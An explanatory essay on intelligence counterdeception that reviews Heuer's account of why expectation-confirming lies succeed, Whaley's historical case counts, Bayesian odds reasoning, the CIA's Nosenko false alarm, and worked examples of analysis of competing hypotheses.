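# Counterdeception methods drawn from wartime deceptions, and how well they work

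## What counterdeception is and why confirming lies are hard to catch

Counterdeception means detecting an adversary's attempts to deceive and limiting the harm they do. Intelligence services practise it in peace as well as war. An analyst judges a new report partly by how well it fits what he already knows, since a report that contradicts everything else is often wrong. An adversary who knows what the analyst believes can exploit this habit by sending false reports that fit. These confirming lies look like good evidence, and they become more convincing the more firmly the analyst holds the false belief they support.

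### Deception, misses and false alarms

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) defined deception as "the deliberate misrepresentation of reality done to gain a competitive advantage". Someone who tells a false story that nobody believes has lied but has not deceived anyone. The deceiver wants the target to believe something and then act on it in a way that benefits the deceiver. Daniel and colleagues thought a deception's success should be measured by that benefit, although people often call a deception successful once the target believes it.

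Some deceptions give the target more possibilities to consider. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies staged threats against Scandinavia, southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, which helped to keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them in France. Other deceptions convince the target of a single wrong answer, as Germany did before it attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941 in Operation Barbarossa. The Germans could not hide their build-up along the border, so they passed it off as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. Stalin already believed that Germany would never attack without first issuing an ultimatum, and the deception built on that belief. It left him, in a phrase Daniel and colleagues take from the historian Barton Whaley, "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". A deception that strengthens a false belief the target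 already holds, as this one did, is called expectation-confirming.

Stalin's error was a miss, in which a deception is taken for the truth. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the truth is taken for a deception. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, gives an example. When President Sadat of Egypt announced in November 1977 that he intended to visit Jerusalem, Israeli military intelligence judged that the announcement was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat made the visit and gave a speech there. Heuer suggests that false alarms may be common and seem rare only because historians seldom study them. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. An analyst who treats every report as a plant will never miss a deception, but he will also reject every true warning.

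### Heuer's psychological account

Richards Heuer, a former CIA operations officer, used experimental psychology in a 1981 article to explain why deception works so often. Terrain, weather and the balance of forces usually point an attacker to one obvious course, which the enemy can also see. The attacker can take that course and try to persuade the enemy to expect something else, or do something else while encouraging the enemy to keep expecting the obvious course. Heuer argued that the second kind of deception seldom fails, and he found support in Whaley's count of historical cases, most of which exploited what the target already believed.

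His explanation rests on several habits of mind. People tend to perceive what they expect, especially when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is in intelligence work. Early exposure to unclear evidence makes this worse. Experiments by Bruner and Potter in 1964 showed that people who first see a blurred image have more trouble recognising it later, even when the picture becomes clearer. An analyst who has followed a crisis since its first confused reports may therefore judge it less accurately than a minister who comes to it late, with better information and no earlier impression to defend.

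Once the impression exists, analysts fit new reports into it. Because the evidence arrives in small pieces, none of them enough to overturn the impression, analysts never weigh the pieces together. American analysts said, for example, that before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 they hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's. During the Second World War the British tried to discredit a German agent whom they had secretly turned, hoping to make their other double agents look more trustworthy. The Germans went on believing in him even when his behaviour was blatantly suspicious. Heuer considers this an extreme case of a general tendency to explain away awkward facts, which means that leaks and stray true reports endanger a deception much less than its planners fear.

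Missing evidence is easy to overlook. In an experiment published in 1978, Fischhoff and colleagues gave one group of subjects a full "fault tree", a diagram of everything that might go wrong with an undertaking, and gave another group a version with branches removed. The second group failed to notice gaps that should have been easy to recognise, and their judgments suffered. A deceiver can therefore leave things out at little risk. An analyst can guard against this by asking what signs the enemy's suspected plan would have produced, whether anyone could have seen them, and what follows if nobody did.

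Recovering from a deception is hard because impressions persist after the evidence that created them is discredited. In 1975, Ross and colleagues asked people to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones, and told them, at random, that they had done well or badly. The experimenters then revealed that the scores had been fixed in advance, but the subjects' impressions of their own ability persisted, as did the impressions of people who had only watched. Heuer suggests an explanation, which he admits is somewhat speculative, that people build a causal story around the evidence and the story still seems plausible once the evidence is discredited. If he is right, a double agent's reports may go on shaping an analyst's judgment after the agent is exposed.

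It is less certain than the article's confident tone suggests how far these findings apply to intelligence work. None of the three experiments included an opponent who chose the evidence to match what the subject believed. Heuer acknowledged that it is hard to generalise from the laboratory, and hard to show that a cognitive bias was the main cause of any particular historical misjudgment. He had repeated several experiments with working analysts and found the same effects, but these were informal classroom demonstrations and he did not report their results. The account gives good reason to expect similar problems in intelligence work, but does not show how large they would be.

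Two obvious remedies for lies that confirm existing beliefs have serious limits. One is to collect more information. Experiments that Heuer reviewed found that extra information generally raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy, because they interpreted it in light of the view they already had. He allowed an exception for new information that distinguishes sharply between the possibilities. The other remedy is to be more suspicious. A little suspicion can help analysts who have never considered deception. Beyond that, suspicion makes them trust all their evidence less, so they fall back on their preconceptions. If the deceiver has been confirming those preconceptions, the true reports will be the ones that don't fit, so suspicious analysts will reject them and accept the lies.

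Deception is also an appealing explanation because it attributes puzzling events to a single coherent plan, when the real cause may be a blunder or a disobeyed order. An analyst who assumes deception can make almost any fact fit that assumption, including the absence of any sign of deception.

### What makes evidence count

All these errors involve asking whether a report agrees with one favoured hypothesis. The better question is whether the report would have been less likely to appear if that hypothesis were false. Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more probable under one hypothesis than under another, and the likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic it is: the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability under a stated alternative. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of trials inside the CIA, put the rule for using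 it in one line:

R = P × L

P is the odds on a hypothesis before the new evidence, L is the likelihood ratio and R is the odds afterwards. In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops move to a border, and an analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not, so L is 2. If the analyst had put the odds on war at 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) before the troops moved, they rise to 2 to 4 (33%).

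The answer depends on what the alternative includes. If "no war" might mean that the larger country is only trying to frighten its neighbour, troops at the border are almost as likely without a war as with one, so L falls to about 1 and the report changes nothing. Deception lowers L on purpose, by making evidence appear when the hypothesis it supports is false. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) gives the example of analysts who detect krypton gas in a country, take it for a by-product of uranium enrichment, and conclude that the country has a nuclear weapons programme. They have considered how likely enrichment is given krypton, but not how likely krypton is without enrichment. It might be quite likely, because engineers use the gas to test pipelines for leaks, or because a government that wants its neighbours to believe it has a bomb releases some deliberately.

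In principle, an analyst can protect himself by lowering L for any report that an enemy could have planted. But Zlotnick saw that an analyst's opinion of whether a report is accurate depends on his opinion of the hypotheses. The formula combines these judgments correctly but doesn't fix them if they are wrong. In 1962, for example, Cuban refugees said they had seen objects like medium-range missiles near Havana, and an analyst who thought Moscow would never be so foolish as to put missiles in Cuba had a reason to doubt them.

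The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. For deception they depend on the base rate, meaning how often deception occurs among cases of the same kind. Suppose that it occurs in 5% of cases, and that some method catches 80% of deceptions but also flags 10% of honest cases. In a thousand cases the results would be these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 40 | 10 | 50 |
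| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, or about 30%. The method is still informative, since an alarm raises the probability of deception from 5% to 30% and the lack of one lowers it to about 1%. But an officer who acts on every alarm will be wrong more than twice as often as he is right. Catching every deception would raise the share of real alarms only to about 34%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to about 46%. If half of all cases were deceptions, 89% of the original method's alarms would be real.

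Nobody knows whether an analyst is working in a setting where deception is rare or one where it is common. Stech and Elsässer treat it as rare and think people handle it badly for that reason. Heuer observed that memory makes deception seem more common, because historians write about deceptions and seldom about operations that involved none. Theodore Sarbin, the psychologist in the Naval Postgraduate School group behind the 1980 volume, rejected the statistical approach altogether. He regarded each strategic deception as unique and wanted people with a gift for empathy to judge whether suspect information formed a credible plot, but a competent deceiver supplies a credible plot too. His objection to statistics is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of how common deception is, including 5%, but anyone who decides whether to believe a report is still making some guess about how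 common lies are.

On Heuer's account, the 95 false alarms in the table would fall mostly on honest reports that contradict the prevailing view, which are the ones an analyst most needs when that view is wrong. The table leaves this out by treating the false alarms as randomly distributed among honest reports.

### Where the methods came from

The earliest ideas came from wartime practice. R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Staff during the Second World War, later drew on it for a theory of how to unmask a "spoof" by comparing what different channels of information show. In the United States, the subject began with historical research. Whaley, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied Barbarossa and went on to collect cases from many wars. *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) set out the results. More than a decade later, Daniel and colleagues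 could still name only him and William R. Harris as pioneers of systematic work. Britain and the United States had only recently declassified their files on wartime deception.

The group at the Naval Postgraduate School began meeting in January 1979, and the CIA's research office sponsored its report. Heuer contributed the essay on psychology. CIA's obituary, *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, also describes a personal source of his interest, the case of Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had defected to the Americans. For a decade from the mid-1960s, the agency's operations officers fought over whether the KGB had sent him. Heuer read the case against Nosenko and found it persuasive, then read the case for him and changed his mind. He came to think that both sides had argued like lawyers, picking the evidence that suited them, and that the fault lay in how they reasoned. After a CIA conference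 on deception in 1984, the agency started a week-long course on the subject, which Heuer taught for several years. His procedure for weighing rival explanations developed alongside the course, and Heuer (2007), in *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"*, confirms that he had developed it for the analysis of deception. Many of his readers learned of it from Heuer (1999), *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which collects and updates articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986.

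The obituary also credits the procedure with an early success. An analyst who had just taken the course used it to show that Libya had fooled American intelligence into believing that an accidental fire at its Rabta plant had destroyed a chemical-weapons capability. The story comes from the recollections of James Bruce, who helped to found the course. He does not mention how often its graduates applied the procedure and found no deception, or reported deception where there was none.

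Four methods come from this work and from the practice of intelligence services and armies. In analysis of competing hypotheses, Heuer's procedure, analysts rate each item of evidence against every hypothesis and favour the one with the least evidence that contradicts it. In a search for incongruities, they look for details that are present, absent or too regular in a way they would not be if the thing were genuine. An official devil's advocate is a person or unit assigned to argue against the prevailing judgment, whatever they believe. A red team is a separate group that attacks a plan or judgment, often by reasoning as the adversary would.

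Any counterdeception method may look effective against a lie that contradicts what the analyst thinks, but that is a weak test because, as Heuer pointed out, the analyst's own stubbornness already protects him from such lies. The deceptions that do the damage confirm a false belief the analyst already holds, so the test for each method is whether it helps against those.

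## What counts of historical cases show about surprise and suspicion

Heuer's claim that lies confirming what the target already believes seldom fail rests partly on psychology and partly on a count of historical cases. He used the part of Whaley's *Stratagem* that covers 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where someone tried it. In 79% of the cases, the deceiver exploited an existing belief of the target. Nobody achieved perfect security. The victim always had some more or less specific warning, but it rarely helped.

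### What went into the count

All 68 cases involved surprise or deception, so they cannot show how often military operations involve either. Failed deceptions are also easy to miss, because the only trace of a false story the enemy ignored may be a file in the deceiver's own archive, and a planner whose scheme failed has little reason to write about it. A CIA article on Whaley's work mentions 61 battles that achieved strategic surprise. If those are among the 68 cases, only seven did not achieve it.

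Suppose historians had missed 50 failed deceptions for every 100 on record, 91 of which succeeded. The success rate would then be 91 in 150, or 61%. Historians also miss deceptions that nobody ever uncovered. Those all succeeded, so counting them would raise the rate, but nobody knows whether they outnumber the missed failures.

Coding is also a problem because whoever decides that a deception exploited the target's preconceptions already knows how the operation ended. Leaders hold many beliefs, some of them contradictory, so once a lie has worked it is easy to find a belief that it suited. A fair check would have several coders work independently from case files with the endings removed. Heuer mentions no such check, and a recount using Whaley's codes would only repeat his judgments.

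Even at face value, the two percentages do not establish that lies confirming a preconception work better than other lies, because that would take a separate success rate for each kind. Heuer's wording also leaves it unclear whether the 79% refers to all 68 cases or only to the deceptions among them. If it refers to the deceptions, then in a hundred of them, 79 would exploit a preconception, 21 would not, and nine of the hundred would fail. If all nine failures were among the 21, confirming lies would succeed every time and the others 57% of the time. If all nine were among the 79, confirming lies would succeed 89% of the time and the others every time. Both patterns fit the published figures, although Heuer wrote that Whaley's count confirmed his conclusions from psychology. The 79% is better evidence of what deceivers preferred to do, and experienced planners presumably had reasons for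 preferring it.

The finding about warnings has a similar gap. How far a warning should move an analyst depends on how often such warnings come before an attack and how often they come when no attack follows. Warnings came before the attack in 100% of Whaley's cases. The cases can't show how often warnings come without an attack, because a month of alarming rumours after which nothing happened is not a case of surprise. If rumours of that quality circulate in most months, they are weak evidence of an attack, and the generals who ignored them before a disaster had usually been right to ignore them in the past.

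Whaley did have a comparison group for a different question, whether surprise helps the attacker. His wider collection covers 168 battles in 17 wars. According to the CIA article, attackers who achieved intense surprise lost only one of 50 battles and far exceeded their objectives in 17. In 50 battles without initial surprise, attackers lost 30 and did substantially better than their commander expected in only one. The average casualty ratio favoured the attacker by 15 to 1 with surprise and by 1.7 to 1 without it.

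A few very one-sided battles can greatly raise an average of ratios, and an army that can arrange a surprise is probably better led. A coder may also be readier to call a surprise "intense" when the attack went very well. Still, one defeat in 50 against 30 in 50 is a wide gap, and it gives commanders a good reason to keep attempting surprise. It is of little use to a defender who wants to detect an attempt, because the defenders who escaped surprise may have been alert, lucky, or facing an attacker who made no effort to hide.

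### Ten compromised war plans

Whaley found ten cases in which detailed plans reached the enemy before an intended attack. In five, the attacker had fabricated the plans to deceive the enemy, and in the other five, a breach of security had exposed real plans. The enemy believed all five fabricated plans and rejected four of the five real ones as fabrications.

The officers who judged these plans were therefore right in one case out of ten. They would have been right five times if they had either believed every plan or rejected every plan. Someone judging all ten plans by coin toss would do this badly only about 1% of the time. The officers seem to have been following a rule that tended to give the wrong answer.

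Officers probably judged captured plans by their plausibility. A deceiver writes a false plan to match what the enemy expects, while a genuine plan for a surprise attack contains something the enemy does not expect. An officer who asks whether a captured plan makes sense, given everything else he knows, will therefore tend to accept the false one and reject the genuine one. Neither more trust nor more suspicion would have fixed this, since the same habit produced both kinds of error.

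Ten cases are very few, however, and selection bias probably makes the result look worse than it should. When an enemy captures a genuine plan and believes it, he prepares for the attack, and the attacker may lose surprise or call off the operation. Such episodes are less likely to appear in a list of strategic surprises, so the genuine plans on the list are disproportionately ones the enemy rejected. The ten plans are good evidence that judging by plausibility can go badly wrong, but not of how often it does.

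### Three obvious remedies

Heuer assumed that deception is hard to detect and criticised three common proposals for dealing with this. The first was to collect more intelligence, as the United States had been doing for years. He granted that advances in technical collection had improved answers to specific, narrow questions, but they had contributed little to estimates of an adversary's intentions, strategy or politics. Since extra information also tends to raise confidence more than accuracy, he wanted any counterdeception programme to give analysis priority over collection.

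The best reply to Heuer's objection is his own advice to deceivers. He recommended controlling as many of the target's channels as possible, because people place more confidence in a small, consistent body of evidence than in a larger one that contains contradictions. If so, a defender should gain from an independent channel, one that the deceiver neither controls nor can anticipate, even if it yields only one report. Heuer's objection applies more strongly to hiring a tenth agent, who may be as compromised as the other nine, than to taking the first photograph of the airfield that all nine describe. Analysts may still explain away a photograph that contradicts the agents, as the victims in Whaley's cases did with their warnings, but without it they would have only the agents' reports to go on.

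The second proposal was for analysts to be more alert to deception. Some critics of the CIA thought its analysts were not tough-minded enough and had fallen for a long-running Soviet deception about strategic missiles. Heuer found no agreement on whether the analysts were too trusting, and no objective way to measure how trusting they were. He thought some habits of mind make analysts suspect deception too much, but that analysts and leaders also often avoid the subject, because taking the possibility seriously weakens their evidence and makes it harder to reach any conclusion.

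His more important argument was that alertness can backfire. He compared analysts to a magician's audience, whose alertness does not protect it because the magician uses it to direct their attention. Zlotnick's rule, R = P × L, shows how the damage occurs. Suppose an attack is coming in the south, but an analyst puts the odds at 4 to 1 that it will come in the north. He receives two reports. The enemy planted one of them, which points north, and he judges it twice as likely if the attack is coming there, so L is 2. The other is true and points south, and he judges it eight times as likely if the attack is coming in the south, so L is 1/8. What he concludes depends on which reports he distrusts:

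| What the analyst does | Odds on the north | Probability of the north |
|---|---|---|
| Believes both reports | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Distrusts both | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Distrusts only the report that does not fit his view | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Distrusts only the planted report | 1 to 2 | 33% |

An analyst who doubts every report equally ends up further from the truth than one who believes them all. An analyst who directs his suspicion at the report that does not fit does worst, and Heuer thought an alert analyst would almost certainly do this. Suspicion helps only if the analyst distrusts the right report, and a general instruction to watch for deception does not help him identify it.

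Part of the reply is that, as Heuer himself concedes, a little suspicion helps analysts who have never considered deception. The effect of a warning also depends on what it contains. "Beware of deception" lowers L for everything, whereas "the enemy has turned the agent in Lisbon" lowers it for only one source. It would take experiments, rather than history, to show whether people can make proper use of even a specific warning.

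Abraham Ben-Zvi made the third proposal in a 1976 study of surprise attacks. He separated strategic assumptions, which are long-held beliefs about what an adversary will do, from tactical indicators, which are specific current signs that an attack is coming. In 1941 Americans assumed that Japan recognised their military superiority and so wanted to avoid war at all costs. In 1973 Israelis assumed that the Arab states would not attack until they had enough air power to control the skies. Ben-Zvi examined Pearl Harbor, the German attack on the Soviet Union, China's intervention in Korea, China's 1962 attack on India and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. In all five cases, the victims had tactical indicators but discounted them because they conflicted with the strategic assumptions. He concluded that the indicators deserved more weight.

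Heuer thought this advice might well be sound, since people generally reject unwelcome information too quickly. But he objected to the choice of cases, because all five ended in an attack. Ben-Zvi did not examine occasions when analysts correctly dismissed alarming indicators as manoeuvres or bluff. An analyst who always gave indicators more weight would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, and could not know beforehand which he was doing in a given case.

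In Ben-Zvi's defence, a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. If a precautionary mobilisation costs C and would prevent a loss of B, it is worth ordering whenever the probability of attack exceeds C divided by B. If the loss is twenty times the cost, the threshold is 5%, and a government should accept up to 19 false alarms for each real attack. Barbarossa also supports him, since an analyst who gave more weight to the German troops on the border and less to the cover story would have been closer to the truth.

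The calculation becomes less favourable when the enemy can produce the indicators himself. According to Heuer, a watch office, whose staff look out for signs of attack, will tend to overestimate the chance of one, so it is hard to convince that nothing is happening. But the enemy can provoke several alerts when he has no attack planned, so that the office's superiors take the next one less seriously. The defender also has to pay for each mobilisation.

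### The Nosenko case

Historians have paid so little attention to false alarms that a well-documented one is valuable. One such case is the CIA's suspicion of the KGB defector Yuri Nosenko, which led to six major internal reviews over 17 years. Heuer, who had followed the case in the 1960s without handling it, later read the files and wrote *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*, a study of how each side had reasoned. The CIA's in-house journal printed it as a secret paper in 1987, and Clark transcribes it in *The Fallacies of Howard J. Osborn and Richards J. Heuer, et al*.

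Nosenko first offered his services to the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. He returned in January 1964, two months after President Kennedy's assassination, and said he wanted to defect immediately. He also said he had been responsible for the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that the KGB had nothing to do with Oswald. CIA officers already suspected that the KGB had sent Nosenko to divert them from leads supplied by an earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn. In April 1964 they confined him and began a hostile interrogation that used psychological intimidation and physical hardship. He was still confined three years later.

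By then the suspicion had grown into a theory, called the master plot, that the KGB had an agent high inside the CIA and was using Nosenko and about a dozen other sources to protect that agent and keep American investigators busy. The idea was reasonable at first, because the KGB had already placed Kim Philby in British intelligence and Heinz Felfe in West German intelligence. Heuer believed the theory in 1965, and in 1987 he still maintained that it would have been irresponsible not to consider it. He thought its supporters went wrong later, when they could no longer notice evidence against it.

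Their treatment of Nosenko's information shows how this happened. When he described a KGB operation that another defector had already reported, they gave him no credit, because the KGB knew that it had lost that operation anyway. When he described a new one, they called the information doubtful because nobody could confirm it. These two responses cannot both be sound. Let H be the hypothesis that the KGB controlled Nosenko, and let E mean that his next report concerns an operation the CIA knows about. Probability theory requires that

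P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E has happened. The analyst's present belief is thus an average of the beliefs he would hold after each possible report. If a report of one kind would make him more suspicious, a report of the other kind must make him less so. Someone who expects to end up more suspicious whatever he hears is not using the report as evidence.

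The theory also led CIA officers to suspect other sources, through what Heuer calls a litmus test, in which an analyst checks a doubtful source against something he regards as certain. The officers were certain of Nosenko's guilt, so they suspected anyone who supported his story. Yuri Loginov, whom the KGB had trained to live abroad under a false identity, had volunteered to work for the CIA in 1961. He reported that Nosenko's defection had disrupted KGB plans, and CIA officers took this as proof that he was part of the plot. They arranged his arrest in South Africa and interrogated him for over three months without getting a confession. They then encouraged a prisoner exchange that returned him to the KGB in July 1969, although he pleaded against it and resisted for four hours at the exchange point. The Soviet authorities may have executed him. Heuer saw every reason to think Loginov was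 genuine.

Most of the case against Nosenko consisted of oddities in his story. Tennent Bagley, deputy chief of the division that ran operations against the Soviet bloc, listed hundreds of them in an 835-page report in 1967. Many had ordinary explanations. Nosenko had told the CIA about an American sergeant who repaired code machines, but a faulty English record wrongly described him as a mechanic. When Nosenko corrected the mistake, his interrogators accused him of changing his story. He also gave three different dates for joining the KGB. According to Heuer, he was hiding that he had failed an examination in Marxism-Leninism and graduated a year late. A KGB officer who had rehearsed a false biography would surely have learned the date.

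These oddities were about as likely if Nosenko was genuine as if he was a plant, so each had a likelihood ratio near 1, and even hundreds of them together proved nothing. Three officers who re-examined the case in 1968 and 1969 agreed that most of Bagley's items were insignificant and reduced the list to 14. Two concluded that Nosenko was genuine, and the third, who had been one of the main advocates of the theory that he was a plant, became much less sure of it.

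Nosenko was cleared by the method Heuer calls cost accounting, which asks whether the adversary would give up so much for the deception. From 1967, Bruce Solie of the CIA's Office of Security questioned Nosenko again, in a friendly way, to learn as much as he could. Nosenko identified, or gave leads to, 238 Americans and about 200 other foreigners in whom the KGB had taken an interest. His description of hidden microphones in the American embassy in Moscow persuaded the State Department to tear out walls, and it found 52 microphones, 47 of them still working. Solie judged that the KGB would not have given all this away.

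Believers in the plot argued that so large a sacrifice must be protecting something even more valuable. Heuer rejected this argument, but he admitted that judging a suspected deception by what the adversary sacrifices for it has a real weakness. Analysts have to guess how much the adversary is willing to lose, and they are most likely to guess wrong when the stakes are exceptionally high, which is also when an elaborate deception is most worthwhile.

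Writing down beforehand what the theory predicted might have settled the matter sooner. If Nosenko was a plant, a long interrogation by people who thought they knew his mission had a good chance of breaking him, but he never confessed. If the KGB had an agent high in the CIA, a thorough search among a limited number of officers should have found him, but it found nobody. Nosenko's best leads should have pointed to expendable agents, but a significant number of his leads exposed valuable ones. Nobody had set these predictions out as tests, so each failed prediction could be treated as a temporary setback.

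Heuer says that his own doubts began when such expectations failed one by one, and that he had never given Bagley's report much weight. According to CIA's obituary, the report persuaded him at first. The discrepancy is a small reminder that the study is a participant's account, written after the agency had made its decision. Heuer himself warned readers that his opinions were not the final word. Bagley never accepted the verdict. In 1981 he sent the new director of the CIA a long paper arguing that Nosenko was a plant, and the sixth review rejected it point by point. Nosenko's story about Oswald remains hard to believe. John Hart, who wrote the fifth review and defended Nosenko before Congress, called it "incredible" and suggested ignoring it.

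The dispute did lasting harm to the agency's work. Officers under suspicion lost their careers, and the fear that a traitor would betray any new Soviet recruit crippled operations against the Soviet Union. Clearing Nosenko may also have done harm. In an introduction that Clark also reproduces, the editor H. Bradford Westerfield praised Heuer's study but thought the decision had contributed to years of reluctance to suspect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who was working for Moscow.

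## How analysis of competing hypotheses works, and what a planted lie does to it

The CIA officers who suspected Nosenko compared each new fact with one theory and usually found a way to make it fit. In analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, an analyst compares each fact with several theories at once. Heuer wanted analysts to do this on paper because he thought most people cannot hold three or more theories in mind and also remember how every report bears on each.

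Heuer ran agents before he came to the subject. By 1975 he feared that his position in the Nosenko affair would stop him rising further in operations. According to CIA's obituary, a neighbour who ran the agency's Office of Political Research suggested that he join a unit there that developed methods of political analysis. Pope, Jøsang and McAnally (2006), in *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, date ACH to the mid or late 1970s, some years before he taught it on the CIA's deception course. His 1981 article already contained the main idea, though not the matrix. He wanted each analyst to test several hypotheses, some that assumed deception and some that did not, and to use written aids to make weighing them together easier.

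### The eight steps

Heuer set out the full procedure in a chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*:

1. List the possible hypotheses. A group of people with different backgrounds suggests every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges how likely it is. More than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include your own assumptions about the opponent, and anything you would expect to see but have not seen.
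3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it.
4. Refine the matrix. Reword or merge hypotheses, and move evidence that does not help to distinguish between them to a separate list.
5. Work down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
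6. Return to the few items that drive the conclusion, and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and not only the favourite.
8. State in advance which future events would show that the judgment needs to change.

Analysts naturally take their favourite hypothesis and see how well the evidence supports it, and step 3 departs furthest from that habit. Heuer invents an example in which analysts ask whether Iraq will retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein is consistent with every answer, since he might say one thing and do another. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because Iraq would be more likely to send them if it were planning to retaliate.

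Heuer ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them because supporting evidence is easy to find. Many facts may fit a favoured explanation and fit its rivals equally well, whereas one fact that truly conflicts with an explanation may be enough to reject it. He took the principle from science. Pope and colleagues doubt that it carries over to intelligence, where the evidence is untrustworthy and the people under study may behave irrationally or lie. They argue that the true hypothesis may then be the one with the most evidence against it.

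Counting inconsistent items gives weak and strong evidence against a hypothesis the same weight, because "inconsistent" usually means unlikely rather than impossible. Five independent items that are each 80% as likely under one hypothesis as under its rival lower the first hypothesis's odds against the rival by a factor of about three. A single item that is 5% as likely lowers them by a factor of 20. Heuer called the count only a rough ranking and told analysts to make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the matrix.

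The procedure also has analysts consider deception at several steps. In step 1, they should keep it on the list of hypotheses at least until a systematic search has found no evidence of it. Heuer points out that a competent deceiver would not leave evidence in plain view, so a lack of evidence leaves deception unproven rather than disproved. In step 3, they can rate how easily someone could fake each item of evidence. In step 6, they check whether the opponent knows about their key sources, and consider the motive, means, costs and benefits of a deception as the opponent's planner would.

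Heuer illustrates the value of this with India's nuclear tests of 1998. American intelligence had reported no sign that India would test soon. Suppose that analysts see no preparations 10% of the time if India prepares openly, 80% of the time if it prepares secretly, and always if it is not preparing. Seeing nothing then cuts the odds of an open test, relative to no test, to a tenth, but cuts the odds of a secret test by only a fifth. Heuer thought ACH would certainly have put the secret test on the list, and found it hard to imagine that this would not have made analysts more alert to it. However, he was writing after the tests, when everyone knew that the list had needed to include a secret test.

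### A worked matrix

Suppose that an enemy may attack at A, where everyone expects him, or at B. He plans to attack at B, and he plants five reports that point to A. A lookout also happens to see troops near B. The analyst considers three hypotheses:

| Evidence | H1: attack at A | H2: attack at B, feint at A | H3: attack at B, no feint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five planted reports pointing to A | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent (5) |
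| One stray sighting pointing to B | Inconsistent (1) | Consistent | Consistent |
| Total inconsistencies | 1 | 0 | 5 |

If the analyst does not think of H2, he compares only H1 and H3. H1 has 1 inconsistency and H3 has 5, so he wrongly concludes that the attack will come at A, and his table supports that conclusion. Concentrating on evidence against each hypothesis has not protected him, because every planted report that supports an attack at A also counts against an undisguised attack at B.

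The analysis therefore depends on whether somebody lists H2. Heuer cites 1980 research by Gettys and colleagues, which found that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. He thought it too much to expect one analyst to make the strongest case both for and against deception on a problem as large as the Soviet missile programme. He suggested a counterdeception staff to represent the deception view, since nobody on the analytical side of American intelligence had that job.

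Once H2 is on the list, it ranks first with no inconsistencies, and in this case it is true. But suppose the attack really is coming at A, the five reports are honest, and the lookout has mistaken a supply convoy for an assault force. The analyst would fill in the same marks and wrongly reach the same conclusion. Stray sightings are common in war, so an analyst who goes by the number of inconsistencies would suspect a feint most of the time. He could also add a fourth hypothesis, that the enemy will attack at A and staged the sighting at B as a feint. This would have no inconsistencies either, so it would tie with H2, and the two would require opposite deployments.

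### The same evidence with probabilities

Zlotnick's rule, which multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio L of each item, makes finer distinctions. H3 drops out, because five reports pointing to A would be very unlikely without a feint. Suppose that the analyst starts with odds of 7 to 1 on H1 over H2, and that the enemy has made the planted reports look just like those that would precede a real attack at A. They are then equally likely under both hypotheses, so L is 1 and they change nothing. Suppose also that the sighting is three times likelier under H2, when troops really are gathering near B, than under H1:

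7/1 × 1 × 1/3 = 7/3

The probability of an attack at A falls from 88% to 70%. The inconsistency count favoured H2 after this one sighting, but the odds are still more than two to one against it. Three independent sightings reduce the odds of an attack at A to 7/1 × 1/27 = 7/27, a probability of 21%.

Unlike a count of inconsistencies, probabilities also penalise vague hypotheses. Suppose H2 said only that the enemy would attack at B and stage a feint at one of four other places, including A, all equally likely. Reports pointing to A would be a quarter as likely under H2 as under H1, and they would raise the odds on H1 from 7:1 to 28:1. The matrix would still show no inconsistencies for this vague version of H2. The precise version, which puts the feint at A, is the better hypothesis here because an enemy who wants to confirm what the analyst expects will naturally choose A, but the analyst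 has to give that reason.

The weak point of the calculation is its starting odds of 7 to 1. In an expectation-confirming deception, those odds reflect the false belief that the enemy is exploiting. If he helped to create that belief with earlier lies, giving his latest five reports an L of 1 does not remove the effect of those lies. An analyst who started from even odds would need only one sighting to put the probability of an attack at B at 75%.

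He may also not know whether the reports are planted. Suppose that every agent reports A if the attack is coming there, and that under H2 an agent reports A only if the enemy controls him, which the analyst thinks is 50% likely. One report pointing to A then has an L of 2. If the five agents are independent, the analyst can multiply 2 by itself five times, giving 32. If they all belong to one network, the enemy controls all of them or none, so under H2 the chance that all five report A is 1/2 instead of 1/32. The five reports together are worth no more than one:

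| How the analyst treats the five reports | Combined L | Odds on A after one sighting | Odds on A after three sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| As five independent agents | 32 | 224 to 3 (99%) | 224 to 27 (89%) |
| As one network the enemy may control | 2 | 14 to 3 (82%) | 14 to 27 (34%) |
| As one network the enemy does control | 1 | 7 to 3 (70%) | 7 to 27 (21%) |

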